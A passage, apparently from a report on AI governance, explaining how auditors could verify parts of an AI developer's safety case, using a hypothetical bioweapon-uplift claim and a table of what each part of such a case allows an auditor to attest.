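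A safety case for a general-purpose model has one advantage over an ordinary audit claim, which is that the developer can base it on what the model cannot do instead of on a list of uses. If a model cannot write working code, nobody needs to list the ways hackers might use its code. This advantage shrinks as models improve. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold, which brings back the open-ended question of whether anyone can get around them.

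Suppose a developer claims that version 5 of its model, when used through its app, does not significantly help novices make a biological weapon. Its main evidence is a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. An auditor could attest to some parts of this case but not others.

| Part of the case | Example | What an auditor could attest |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The trial found no benefit | Reasonable assurance that the developer ran the trial as described and reported all its results |
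| Version | The app runs the model from the trial | Reasonable assurance, from file fingerprints and settings |
| Assumption | The novices in the trial resemble real attackers | Usually limited assurance that the assumption is reasonable |
| Reasoning | No benefit in the trial means no significant help in real use | A specialist's agreement or disagreement, with reasons |
| Completeness | The case covers every way the model could help | That the developer followed a stated search procedure, but not that the search found everything |
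| Main claim | The model is safe for this use | No assurance on the outcome |

Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would verify most or all aspects of a developer's safety cases at AAL-2 and every material aspect at AAL-3. Even when an auditor has checked every part, the whole case can warrant less confidence than any single part. If a case needs eight independent steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 66%. Developers also write safety cases to persuade, so the auditor should look for routes to harm that the case omits as well as faults in how it treats the routes it covers.

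A safety case is easier to maintain than a single opinion, because the auditor can trace which parts an update affects. If the developer replaces the model but keeps the app, the auditor needs a new trial but may be able to reuse the evidence on the app's filters. If the developer gives the model a web browser, the trial no longer matches the product, even if the model has not changed.

Even a sound case leaves some risk. An auditor can check that the developer stated that risk fairly, but whether it is acceptable is for the company's board to decide or, when the people at risk are outside the company, for a regulator.
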